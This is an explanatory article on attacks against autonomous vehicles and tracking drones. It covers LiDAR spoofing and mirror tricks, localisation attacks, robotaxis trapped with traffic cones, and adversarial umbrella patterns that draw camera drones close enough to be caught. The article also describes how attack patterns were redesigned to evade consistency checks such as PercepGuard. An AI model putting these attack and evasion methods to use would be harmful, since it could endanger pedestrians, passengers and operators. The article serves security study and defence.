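Until recently, researchers had tried these attacks mainly on stationary sensors. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a paper by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented at the 2025 NDSS conference, lists eight earlier physical experiments. The fastest target moved at 5 km/h, and none of the vehicles was controlled by driving software. The team built a system that automatically tracks an approaching car and can attack its LiDAR from 110 metres away.

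They tested it on a private road. A person drove the car towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack. At 60 km/h, high-frequency removal hid the pedestrian from the detector 96% of the time at distances of 20 to 30 metres, and every time between 30 and 70 metres.

A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop, not counting reaction time. If the car detects the pedestrian at 20 metres and starts braking 0.3 seconds later, it has 15 metres left. At constant deceleration, it reaches the pedestrian's position at $60\sqrt{1-15/20}=30$ km/h.

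### How far pulse fingerprinting protects the sensor

The team doesn't identify the sensor in that test as having pulse fingerprinting, a feature of some newer models. A sensor with this feature appears to send its pulses in pairs, vary the gap within each pair, and accept an echo only if the gap matches. Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, but it also blocks many false pulses.

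A flood of pulses can still contain the right gap by chance, and this becomes more likely as the pulses get closer together. But a laser that fires too fast overheats and becomes too weak to drown out the real echo. Sato and colleagues avoided this by firing rapidly only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In stationary tests on two fingerprinted sensors, the older attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the targeted area, while the new one removed 96% and 100%. A third fingerprinted sensor was vulnerable even to the older attack, probably because its check was too loose.

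Fingerprinting helped more on the road than those figures suggest. The table compares the two road tests at 60 km/h and also shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian when there was no attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Older attack, first sensor | Missed without attack | New attack, fingerprinted sensor | Missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
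| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

If every missed pedestrian counts as a successful attack, the new attack had no measurable effect between 20 and 30 metres, where it matters most. The detector already missed the pedestrian half the time without the attack. The figures within 10 metres are harder to trust, because the detector did worse without the attack than with it.

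The team blames the weaker result on its own equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's signal and so did not fire when it should have. Better equipment could presumably improve the result somewhat. Manufacturers could respond with more complex fingerprints, but these need more pulses per measurement. The extra pulses require either more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or weaker pulses, which shorten the range.

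### When driving software was in control

Sato and colleagues also tested whether these detection failures would affect driving, using a small vehicle run by Autoware, a popular open-source driving program. Without interference, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. Under the removal attack, it failed to detect the dummy and drove into it. When the team instead added a false wall to the LiDAR data, the vehicle stopped in front of it for as long as the attack lasted.

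The crash happened at 5 km/h and the stop at 15 km/h. A person was driving in the fast tests, so no experiment combined high speed with automated control. The software relied on LiDAR alone to detect obstacles, using an older sensor with a predictable scan. A robotaxi also has cameras and radar, and its operator may have added undisclosed defences.

Sato and colleagues consider an attack on a public road technically feasible on flat, straight stretches, though it would take considerable engineering effort. According to their conference slides, they warned five LiDAR suppliers and eight self-driving companies before publication, and one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate. They also point out that their attack leaves a conspicuous patch of random points, which defenders could use to detect it. Software that recognised the patch could at least slow the car down, even if it couldn't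 tell what was behind it.

### Making a car lose its place

A driverless car also uses LiDAR to work out where it is, often to within centimetres. Software compares each new scan with a stored map or with earlier scans and looks for the position and heading $T$ that solves

$$\min_{T}\sum_i e(Tp_i)^2 .$$

Here $p_i$ is a point in the new scan, $Tp_i$ is where that point would lie if the car were at $T$, and $e$ is the distance from there to the nearest matching point. In a street with one long, smooth wall, the wall determines the car's sideways position but not how far along the street it is. If only a single building ahead determines that distance, an attacker who removes the building's points lets the estimate shift along the wall with almost no increase in the sum.

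*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for how much the match at each place depends on points in one direction. Open areas with few features score higher than streets with buildings on all sides. In simulation, removal attacks from a site chosen using this score caused an average position error of 14.1 metres, compared with 1.1 metres from random sites.

The team then attacked the LiDAR of a real ground vehicle and ran three common localisation programs on the data. Removing points shifted the estimated path by 4.2, 6.1 and 8.4 metres, all more than a typical lane's width. Adding a false wall shifted it by 2.8 to 4.8 metres. A shift of as little as 0.29 metres can put a car over the lane line on a local road, so even the weakest result was almost ten times what an attacker would need. However, the programs relied on LiDAR alone, without motion sensors or satellite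 navigation (which attackers can also deceive with false signals). The team had also limited the sensor's range to 50 metres to make parts of the course more vulnerable.

*SLAMSpoof* suggested adding an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, so lasers can't spoof it. A year later, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) showed that this isn't enough if the software simply blends the sensor's data with the LiDAR's. The new attack also works in places full of buildings or furniture. It adds a false wall whose shape pulls the scan match consistently in one direction, and moves the wall so that the errors build up from scan to scan. The movement between scans stays small enough that the software doesn't reject the false points as outliers.

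In simulated attacks from 100 locations along each of three courses, the new method caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. Two of the three localisation programs already combined LiDAR with inertial data. In a real indoor test, the success rate was close to 100% for all three, but each program was run 100 times on the recorded data with different random settings. The result shows that the programs failed consistently on those recordings, but is weaker evidence of how often a new attack would work. The sensor was again an older model, and the researchers expect random timing or fingerprinting to limit the attack.

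Their proposed defence, ISD-SLAM, keeps the two sources apart. It compares the movement calculated from LiDAR with the movement calculated from inertial sensors, and combines the differences in direction and speed into one number:

$$D=w_1E_{\text{direction}}+w_2E_{\text{speed}} .$$

When $D$ passes a threshold, the car discards its LiDAR position and relies on inertial data until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the system caught 97% of the errors. The team hasn't tested the system on a real vehicle, and says the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are hard to set for an unknown route.

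Inertial navigation also drifts. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error after $t$ seconds is $\tfrac12\cdot0.01\,t^2$ metres, which reaches 0.29 metres in under eight seconds. Wheel sensors slow the drift, but the defence is better suited to driving past an attacker than to a long journey without LiDAR.

### Mirrors

An attacker can also redirect the LiDAR's own light. Earlier studies used reflective aluminium mats to make points disappear from the scan. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors to hide real objects from the LiDAR and to make it detect false ones. A fingerprint check can't detect these attacks, because the pulses come from the sensor itself.

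A tilted mirror in front of an obstacle sends the pulses off in another direction, so that they never reach the obstacle. To create a phantom, the mirror directs the pulses onto some other surface, from which they return by the same route. The sensor assumes that light travels in a straight line, so it places the surface behind the mirror, at a distance of

$$d=d_{\text{sensor to mirror}}+d_{\text{mirror to surface}} .$$

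If a mirror 6 metres from a LiDAR sensor reflects the laser beam onto a wall 4 metres from the mirror, the sensor records an object 10 metres away in the direction of the mirror.

When the team placed a mirror between a stationary car and a traffic cone 4 metres ahead, the cone vanished from the LiDAR data at every angle they tried. The software marked the space containing the cone and mirror as free, but the team did not let the car drive into them. To create a phantom obstacle, they placed mirrors beside a turn and let Autoware drive a Kia Soul towards it at 8 km/h. With the largest set of mirrors, the software detected a vehicle with 74% confidence, and the car stopped either well before the turn or abruptly in the middle of it, depending on the mirrors' angle. Yahia and colleagues also report collisions in which a following car hits the one that has braked, but these took place only in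 a simulator.

In tests, a thermal camera detected both tricks. The mirror appeared as a cool rectangle against the warmer road, and the phantom gave off no heat. On a hot day, the temperature contrast could be too weak to help.

### Whether more sensors make the car safe

Manufacturers and researchers often trust sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the surroundings. For example, a false object that a laser creates in the LiDAR data should not appear in the camera image. Whether this mismatch protects the car depends on how the car combines the two sources.

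Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of review), distinguish two main designs for sensor fusion. In early fusion, the software aligns raw or lightly processed sensor data, and one model detects objects in the combined data. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software then compares their results. It might, for instance, treat a camera's bounding box and a LiDAR's as the same object if they overlap enough.

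Late fusion needs a rule for when the sensors disagree, and every simple rule leaves the car vulnerable to some attack. Suppose the camera detects 95% of pedestrians and an attacker has removed one from the LiDAR data. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian will still brake 95% of the time, but a car that requires both sensors to agree will never brake. If the attacker adds a phantom pedestrian instead, the first car will brake every time, while the second will ignore it unless the camera also reports a pedestrian by mistake. A developer most worried about collisions will prefer the first rule and accept that attackers can make the car stop.

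Early fusion has no such explicit rule. The model learns from training data how much weight to give each sensor, and may rely so heavily on one that fooling that sensor is enough. Attackers can also try to make the sensors' readings match. A single camera measures direction more accurately than distance, so false LiDAR points placed along the line of sight to a real car can be consistent with the camera image. Khan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which specially made objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at once.

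A review from April 2026 shows how little researchers have tested attacks on sensor fusion or attacks in the real world. Of the 48 studies it covers, 41 examine attacks on the sensors' raw input, and only seven examine attacks on systems that use fusion. Sixteen propose defences aimed at multiple sensors or fusion, often without testing whether fusion would stop the attack. Only 15 include real-world tests.

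Khan and colleagues also propose their own attack, in which an infrared projection would deceive the camera while false points deceive the LiDAR. They only simulated the result, by pasting a pedestrian into recorded camera images and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data. The detector identified a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. But they say the detector was PointPillars, which their paper elsewhere describes as using only LiDAR data. If they used the standard version, the pasted image did not affect the detection, and the test shows only that false LiDAR points can fool a LiDAR detector.

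The laser experiments on moving vehicles also leave open whether sensor fusion is a sufficient defence. Sato and colleagues argue that it is far from sufficient, partly because driverless cars rely so heavily on LiDAR, but the vehicle they crashed used only LiDAR to detect obstacles. Their argument against simply adding more LiDARs is stronger. The sensors usually cover different areas to avoid interfering with one another, so an attacker may need to spoof only the one that faces the obstacle. A camera with its own detector would be a more useful check, because an attacker would have to fool both the camera and the LiDAR at the same time and place.

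### When a false reading becomes a collision

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in another review with the short title *SoK*, traced attacks from 121 papers from the sensor through to the steering and brakes. By their analysis, a false reading usually has to meet three conditions to cause hard braking or a crash. It must last long enough for the tracker to accept it, it must involve something close to the car's path, and data from the attacked sensor must outweigh data from the others when the car combines them.

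Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a false vehicle, or phantom, ahead of the car. A phantom has to appear very close to cause hard braking directly, and placing one within 5 metres is difficult against modern sensors. A moving phantom farther away could work better. If it appears 25 metres ahead in the next lane and drifts sideways, the prediction model may extend its path into the car's own lane once the tracker has followed it for several scans. The planner then brakes for a conflict that is still seconds away. Zhang and colleagues consider the necessary run of false scans achievable with existing methods, but the example comes from expert analysis of how the parts interact rather than a road test.

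The same reasoning applies to the removal attacks. At 60 km/h, a car travels from 30 to 20 metres away from a pedestrian in 0.6 seconds, enough time for six scans. If the tracker needs three detections in a row and the scans are independent, the car would register the pedestrian in about one approach in 4,000 with the first sensor's 96% miss rate, and in 31% of approaches with the fingerprinted sensor's 50% miss rate. If a single detection were enough, the figures would be 22% and 98%, but the car would also brake for any phantom that lasted a tenth of a second.

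## Traffic cones used to stop robotaxis

In November 2026, Denver police were looking for a man who had repeatedly trapped driverless cars and thrown eggs at them. The cars belonged to Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, which had started offering rides in the city in September. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the man pulled his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, which stopped, and then put traffic cones around it to keep it there.

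He did this seven times in October alone. Waymo counts at least 30 attacks since September and reported seven of them to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). The company spent about $2,000 on cleaning, less than $70 per attack if that covers all 30, and had to take the cars out of service temporarily.

The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage and therefore no crime. Waymo says there was damage. On December 3, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still investigating. The man's motive is unknown. His Corolla is registered to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing competitor of Waymo, so he may have a grudge against robotaxis.

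### Cones on the bonnet in San Francisco

Activists in San Francisco had used cones against robotaxis three years earlier. In July 2023, before a vote on letting Waymo and its rival Cruise expand, a group called Safe Street Rebel urged people to put cones on the bonnets of the companies' empty cars. NPR (2023) reported watching two masked people do it. The car's side lights flashed orange, and it stopped and would not move until somebody removed the cone.

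The group campaigns against cars and for public transport. One organiser told reporters that they liked the image of a common traffic cone disabling a car that had cost billions to develop (Wyoming Public Media, 2023). Cruise replied that obstructing its cars could cause congestion for residents (Fortune, 2023). Waymo called the practice vandalism and said the group misunderstood how driverless cars operate (quoted in Slashdot, *Robotaxi Haters In San Francisco Are Disabling the AVs With Traffic Cones*).

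A cone on the bonnet may work differently from cones on the road. Journalists have written that it confuses the car's sensors or blocks its cameras. If so, the car stops because it can't detect its surroundings well enough to drive. In Denver, the cones stood in plain view on the road, so the cars could have stopped without misreading anything.

Some people have stopped robotaxis just by standing in front of them. In San Francisco in autumn 2024, two men did this to a Waymo and pestered the woman inside for her phone number, 404 Media reported. This is more serious than an egging, because the car stayed stopped for the men and left its passenger stuck with them. Crowds have also destroyed stationary Waymos, in San Francisco in February 2024 and during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. No riders or employees were hurt in the Los Angeles attacks, according to Fortune (2025).

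### Why a correct reading still stops the car

Waymo's cars treat cones as the edge of a no-go zone, according to Tangermann. A car that detects the Denver man's cones and stops has read the scene correctly and followed a sensible rule, so the attack succeeds against the system without any error in the model. It isn't entirely clear how much the cones contributed, since the Corolla had already blocked the way and a man was often standing beside the car. But according to the police report, the cones were meant to keep the car from moving.

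Better perception doesn't help against such an attack. A more accurate detector would recognise the cones sooner, and LiDAR would confirm that they were real. Adversarial training and masking don't help either, because the attacker hasn't altered how anything looks. He also doesn't need to know anything about the model or rely on his attack transferring from one model to another, because any driverless car that stops for cones has the same weakness.

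The rule is hard to give up because most cones are genuine. Suppose driving through a real closure does harm worth $H$ on average, and waiting at a fake one costs $W$. If a share $q$ of such cone layouts are genuine, waiting is the better choice as long as

$$qH>(1-q)W,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{W}{W+H}.$$

If $H$ is $10,000 and $W$ is $100, the car should wait whenever more than about 1% of such layouts are genuine, so it should obey the cones even if pranksters placed 98 of every 100 layouts. If the stopped car is blocking an ambulance, $W$ might also be $10,000, and the car should then wait only if at least half of the layouts are genuine.

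A car could use other clues to estimate $q$ for each scene. A few cones around a single car, with no warning signs and no roadworks on the map, probably don't mark a road closure. But a prankster can buy a high-visibility vest to look like a road worker, and police officers at a crash may also put out a few cones without warning signs. A rule that ignores suspicious cones would therefore sometimes ignore real ones in emergencies, where a mistake could be deadly.

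### What remote staff can do

A human driver could get out and move the cones. Waymo's remote staff can assist its cars, and by looking through the cameras they could probably tell an egg-thrower from a road crew, and so whether the closure was real. But they can't pick up a cone, and it would be reckless to let a car push past a person standing next to it.

Remote staff can talk to riders and call for help. NBC Bay Area describes three women in San Francisco who screamed as a group surrounded their Waymo and spray-painted it. One of them called the support line because the car would not move, and it eventually drove away. Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Waymo stopped a car in which two California teenagers were shooting gel beads at things outside and alerted the police, who detained them. The cameras also supply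 evidence, such as the photographs and video Denver police have of the man with the eggs, but this deters little if prosecutors don't consider his behaviour a crime.

How quickly a company frees its cars matters more when many people join in. The average number of cars stuck at any moment equals the number stopped per hour multiplied by the hours each one stays stuck. Thirty attacks in about twelve weeks would keep an average of 0.015 cars stuck, even if each took an hour to free. A crowd that stopped 60 cars an hour would keep 30 stuck at a time if each took half an hour to free, but only five if each took five minutes. Five stuck cars could still cause serious trouble if they were outside a fire station.

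### What a less cautious rule would cost

Robotaxis already cause harm by stopping in the wrong place, even when no one attacks them. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a California driver who said two Waymos had boxed her in for nearly 50 minutes. In Austin, as many as five Waymos blocked police and emergency crews responding to a shooting. San Francisco's fire chief said in 2023 that her department had logged 66 incidents involving driverless cars in just over a year.

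The opposite mistake, moving when a car should stay stopped, is also dangerous. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, contains Waymo's account of the defect, which mentions features designed to keep its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles. This suggests that a rule meant to prevent obstruction may have contributed to the problem.

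In May 2026, another recall covered cars that might slow down without stopping when they detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Here too, the cars could detect the hazard and still respond wrongly. Programming cars to drive past cones more readily would free some of them from pranksters but risk more errors like these. Such errors could injure a child getting off a bus, which is far worse than a company having its car egged.

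### Closed freeway lanes and no attacker

Waymo's cars have also failed to obey cones. In six events in April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

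To the extent that the first explanation is right, these failures also came from the rule. On a freeway, stopping or swerving can itself cause a crash, so the planner has to weigh the cones against other dangers, and it seems to have done that wrongly here. Waymo suspended freeway driving and recalled the software on 3,871 cars. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed cars that might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered one.

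Freeway rides resumed on June 25. On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

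California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers present (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on city streets. The ban will last until the company convinces the department that it has fixed the problem.

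About a week later, Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had no remedy yet for the closed-lane problem when it filed, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

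The April, May and November 5 cases add up to at least 16 entries into closed lanes or construction zones in seven months, though Waymo called the incidents largely isolated. The entries came in clusters, with seven cars making the same mistake on one day. Cars that run the same software tend to fail in the same way. This helps attackers because a trick that works on one car will probably work on the rest, and the Denver man could use the same cones every time.

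### Waymo's crash record

In September 2026, Waymo said its cars had been involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Over roughly 270 million miles, that is 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8.

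The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, also found fewer crashes in a July 2026 study. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The study covered about 50 million miles, which implies only about 64 Waymo crashes, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. The comparison is harder to judge. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

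These rates count crashes, so they leave out most of the incidents in this section, such as cars trapped by cones. They also leave out the incidents in freeway construction zones, where Waymo reported no collisions or injuries but workers in a closed lane were in danger. Almost all the driving behind the rates took place when nobody was trying to deceive the car, so the rates can't show how the cars would cope with a determined attacker.

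### What a lack of reported attacks can show

The people in these incidents used cones, eggs, paint, fire and their own bodies. None of them is reported to have used an adversarial example or aimed a laser at a LiDAR. An attacker who only wants to stop a car has little reason to use either, because a cone is cheaper and more reliable. The experimental attacks on signs and LiDAR would be more useful to someone who wanted a car to hit something, since putting cones around a stationary car can't make it do that.

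Such an attack might also go unnoticed. If a false LiDAR wall made a car brake, this could look like an ordinary false alarm, and a failed attack might leave no visible trace. Someone could check the sensor data for suspicious patterns, but the operator usually holds those data, and outsiders depend on what it discloses. Even Waymo's investigation of the May 18 incidents did not determine whether the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given it too little priority.

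Suppose an operator searched its records of $N$ miles and found no attack of this kind. If its search would detect a share $r$ of all attacks, and attacks occurred independently, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below

$$\frac{3}{rN}.$$

If $N$ is 270 million miles and the search missed no attacks, the limit is one attack per 90 million miles. If the search would catch only 1% of attacks, the limit rises to one per 900,000 miles. Stumpf reports that Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, so at that limit about four attacks could go undetected every week.

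The limit holds only if future attackers behave like past ones, as is also true of perfect scores in laboratory tests of identity checks. Waymo had no driverless service in Denver before September 2026, and by late November one man had attacked its cars there about 30 times.

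## A patterned umbrella that draws in a tracking drone

Some camera drones are designed to follow people. Film-makers use them to record moving subjects, and police forces and border patrols use them to keep suspects in view. In November 2026 the police supplier Axon announced a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). Flock Safety has signed agreements with several cities for an automated drone system that can follow cars (Clark, 2026, *Being Followed By A Drone While Driving?*).

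Skydio's chief executive says autonomous flight could let police add drones without adding an operator for each one (Lawrence, 2026, *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*). That would also leave fewer people watching when a drone flies somewhere it shouldn't.

### How a drone keeps its distance

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, a study from the University of California, Irvine, describe how a typical drone follows someone:

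1. Selection: the user draws a box around a person on the screen, and the tracker stores that part of the image as a template.
2. Search: in each new frame, the tracker looks near the person's last position for the area that best matches the template. It returns a box and a confidence score.
3. Control: the flight software turns the drone or changes its height to keep the box in the centre of the picture. It also moves the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size.

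The last step uses size as a stand-in for distance. If a person of height $H$ stands at a distance $d$ from a camera with focal length $F$ (in pixels), the person's height in the image is

$$h=\frac{FH}{d}.$$

Someone twice as far away looks half as tall. A drone that starts at distance $d_0$ therefore tries to keep the box at a height of $FH/d_0$. Now suppose an attacker makes the tracker report a box only $r$ times as tall as the person. The drone moves forward until

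$$r\,\frac{FH}{d}=\frac{FH}{d_0},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=r\,d_0 .$$

If the drone is set to hold a distance of 10 metres and the boxes are half their true height, it settles at 5 metres. The camera's focal length and the person's height cancel out, so the attacker doesn't need to know either. Halving the box's area isn't enough to bring the drone to 5 metres, because a box with the same proportions would still be 71% of its true height, and the drone would stop at 7.1 metres.

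Xie and colleagues wanted to bring the drone close enough for someone to catch it in a net or knock it down. Most earlier attacks on trackers had a different aim. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) describes the standard attack as adding invisible changes to the image data so that the tracker's box strays from the target. An operator can recover from that by selecting the person again.

### Designing a pattern for an approaching camera

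They printed their pattern on an umbrella, which has a large, fairly flat surface and folds away. The person being followed can point it at the drone and hide behind it.

The pattern has to keep working while the drone approaches. Suppose the tracker locks on to a shape 35 centimetres tall on the umbrella of a person 1.75 metres tall. The shape is a fifth of the person's height, so a drone that starts 10 metres away stops at 2 metres. To bring it within half a metre, the tracker would have to lock on to something less than 9 centimetres tall, which a camera 10 metres away can hardly resolve.

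The team dealt with this by simulating the approach. Their program rendered the umbrella in three dimensions at a series of shrinking distances and looked for one pattern $A$ that worked at all of them. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{A}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\sum_{k}\big(w_1\lVert b_k-b_k^{*}\rVert-w_2\log c_k\big)\Big]+w_3\,TV(A).$$

Here $k$ runs over the simulated distances, $b_k$ is the box the tracker reports and $b_k^{*}$ is the small box the attacker wants. The tracker's confidence $c_k$ has to stay high because the flight software ignores uncertain results. $TV$ penalises abrupt colour changes, as in the eyeglasses experiment, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_3$ balance the aims. Averaging over random distortions $T$ is the method also used to make the toy turtle. The resulting pattern is a cascade of shapes, and the tracker picks out smaller and smaller parts of it as the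 drone gets closer.

The team tested the patterns digitally on videos of people opening umbrellas. A frame counted as a success if the tracker confidently placed a small enough box inside the umbrella, and the score is the average across strict and lenient limits. The team knew the internals of all four trackers it tested. Patterns designed with the drone's approach in mind scored 53.6% across them, and patterns designed without considering it scored 33.9%. A photograph of the person printed on the umbrella scored 36.0%. The photograph requires no machine learning, but it worked much less well when the person or the place changed.

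### The drone that a researcher carried

The study reports a 100% success rate in bringing its own drone close enough to be caught or crashed. For safety, the drone did not fly in these tests. A researcher carried it towards the umbrella until the tracker's box had grown back to its original size, the point at which a flying drone should stop.

The team did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. It counted three levels of success, based on how close the drone came: 9 metres, the range of a net gun; 6 metres, the range of a published attack that projects light into a drone's depth cameras; and 0.5 metres, close enough to hit the drone with the umbrella.

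Two patterns designed for the approach brought the drone within half a metre in every trial. Four patterns not designed for it never did, although they brought the drone within 6 metres in 27 of 28 trials. The half-metre result is the most informative, because some trials began inside the 9-metre limit. It fits the arithmetic above, in which a shape of fixed size can pull the drone only part of the way. But the drone was carried, so momentum, wind and obstacle avoidance did not affect its movement, and the 100% success rate reflects the tracker and the distance rule more than how a drone would behave in flight.

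### Three drones on the market

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones whose software they didn't know. Each made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | started closer | started closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | started closer | started closer | 8 of 10 |

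The DJI remote control displayed the tracker's box, which shrank to a small part of the umbrella as the Mini 4 Pro descended towards the attacker. In separate demonstrations, the team caught this drone with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella. An ordinary black umbrella had no effect on any of the three drones in ten repeated tests, so covering the person alone was not enough.

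The researchers suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro has. The starting distance may matter as much. If the tracker locked on to a shape a fifth of the person's height, a drone starting at 2 metres would stop at 40 centimetres, within the crash limit, while one starting at 12 metres would stop at 2.4 metres. The tests can't distinguish between the two explanations because no drone flew from both distances.

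The success rate is also uncertain, because six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Still, the commercial drones followed the pattern often enough to show that the weakness exists outside the laboratory, something the attacks on road signs mostly failed to show.

### Conditions in which the umbrella failed

Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern contained a shape like a standing person, and the team had computed it without simulating the drone's approach. Patterns computed this way averaged 13.1% in digital tests on trackers they weren't designed for. Patterns designed for the approach, which could pull a drone all the way in, transferred worst, averaging 4.0%.

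Xie and colleagues don't consider this a major obstacle, because an attacker could buy the same drone and reverse-engineer its tracker. That is plausible for a technically skilled criminal group, but much less so for someone who notices an unfamiliar drone on the way home.

Other conditions also weakened the attack:

- Aim: in simulation, the pattern tolerated pointing errors of about 10 degrees but worked much less well at 30 degrees.
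- Unfamiliar surroundings: against known trackers, the score stayed above 56% when either the person or the place was new, but fell to 34% when both were.
- Visible body parts: crouching so that the umbrella covered the whole body improved the results on commercial drones.
- Distance: the team designed the patterns for drones within 20 metres. Some still shrank the box at 30 or 40 metres in phone footage, but no drone flew from that far away.

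The attack still worked when another person walked past, though the team tested this in only one video. The tracker searches only a limited area around its last box, so a passer-by is often outside that area.

### Whether bystanders would notice

The team surveyed 200 people in the United States to find out whether the umbrella would arouse suspicion. They showed a video of someone holding an umbrella in a crowd on a day without rain, and 58% of participants did not notice the umbrella. About 79% saw nothing abnormal about using an umbrella in dry weather. When participants saw pictures of the patterned umbrella and eight ordinary ones on sale, only ten chose the patterned one as the most suspicious.

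This is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems. Participants named only the most suspicious umbrella, so someone who found the attack umbrella odd could still have picked another. The attack also works best when a person crouches behind the umbrella and points it at a drone, which looks stranger than walking through a crowd with it. The drone's operator, who is best placed to stop the attack, would also see the umbrella fill the screen.

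### Checks for consistency over space and time

Some defences look for signs that a tracker's output doesn't fit the rest of the scene. Xie and colleagues tested three, each of which checks something different:

- PercepGuard checks how the box changes over time. A small neural network looks at the last ten boxes and judges whether they look like those of a pedestrian. A box that keeps an unusual shape or moves like a car raises an alarm.
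- VOGUES compares the tracker with other models. A separate detector has to find a person in roughly the same place, and the person's pose has to change in a natural way.
- VisionGuard monitors the vehicle's own motion. It predicts the next speed from recent ones and raises an alarm if the actual speed differs too much.

The team tested each defence against either the basic attack or one redesigned to evade it. To evade PercepGuard, they made the false box human-shaped. For VOGUES, they optimised the pattern against the detector, the pose model and the tracker, so that the outputs of all three would be consistent with a false person. The table gives the average alarm rates for the first two defences.

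| Check | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Basic attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard almost never detected the redesigned attack. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so even more often for an ordinary umbrella. A drone that stopped following its target at each VOGUES alarm would often stop following people with umbrellas in the rain. That might be acceptable if the drone then hovered at its current distance, since a police force may prefer a stationary drone to a captured one.

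VisionGuard missed the attack at every alarm threshold the team tried, including some at which it raised false alarms during normal tracking. It checks for abrupt movements, but a shrinking box can draw the drone in smoothly. The test used only one simulated attack sequence and one simulated normal sequence, so it is weak evidence of how often VisionGuard would miss such attacks.

The redesigned patterns evaded the first two checks and lost at most about ten percentage points in the digital test. Against one tracker, they did better than the original.

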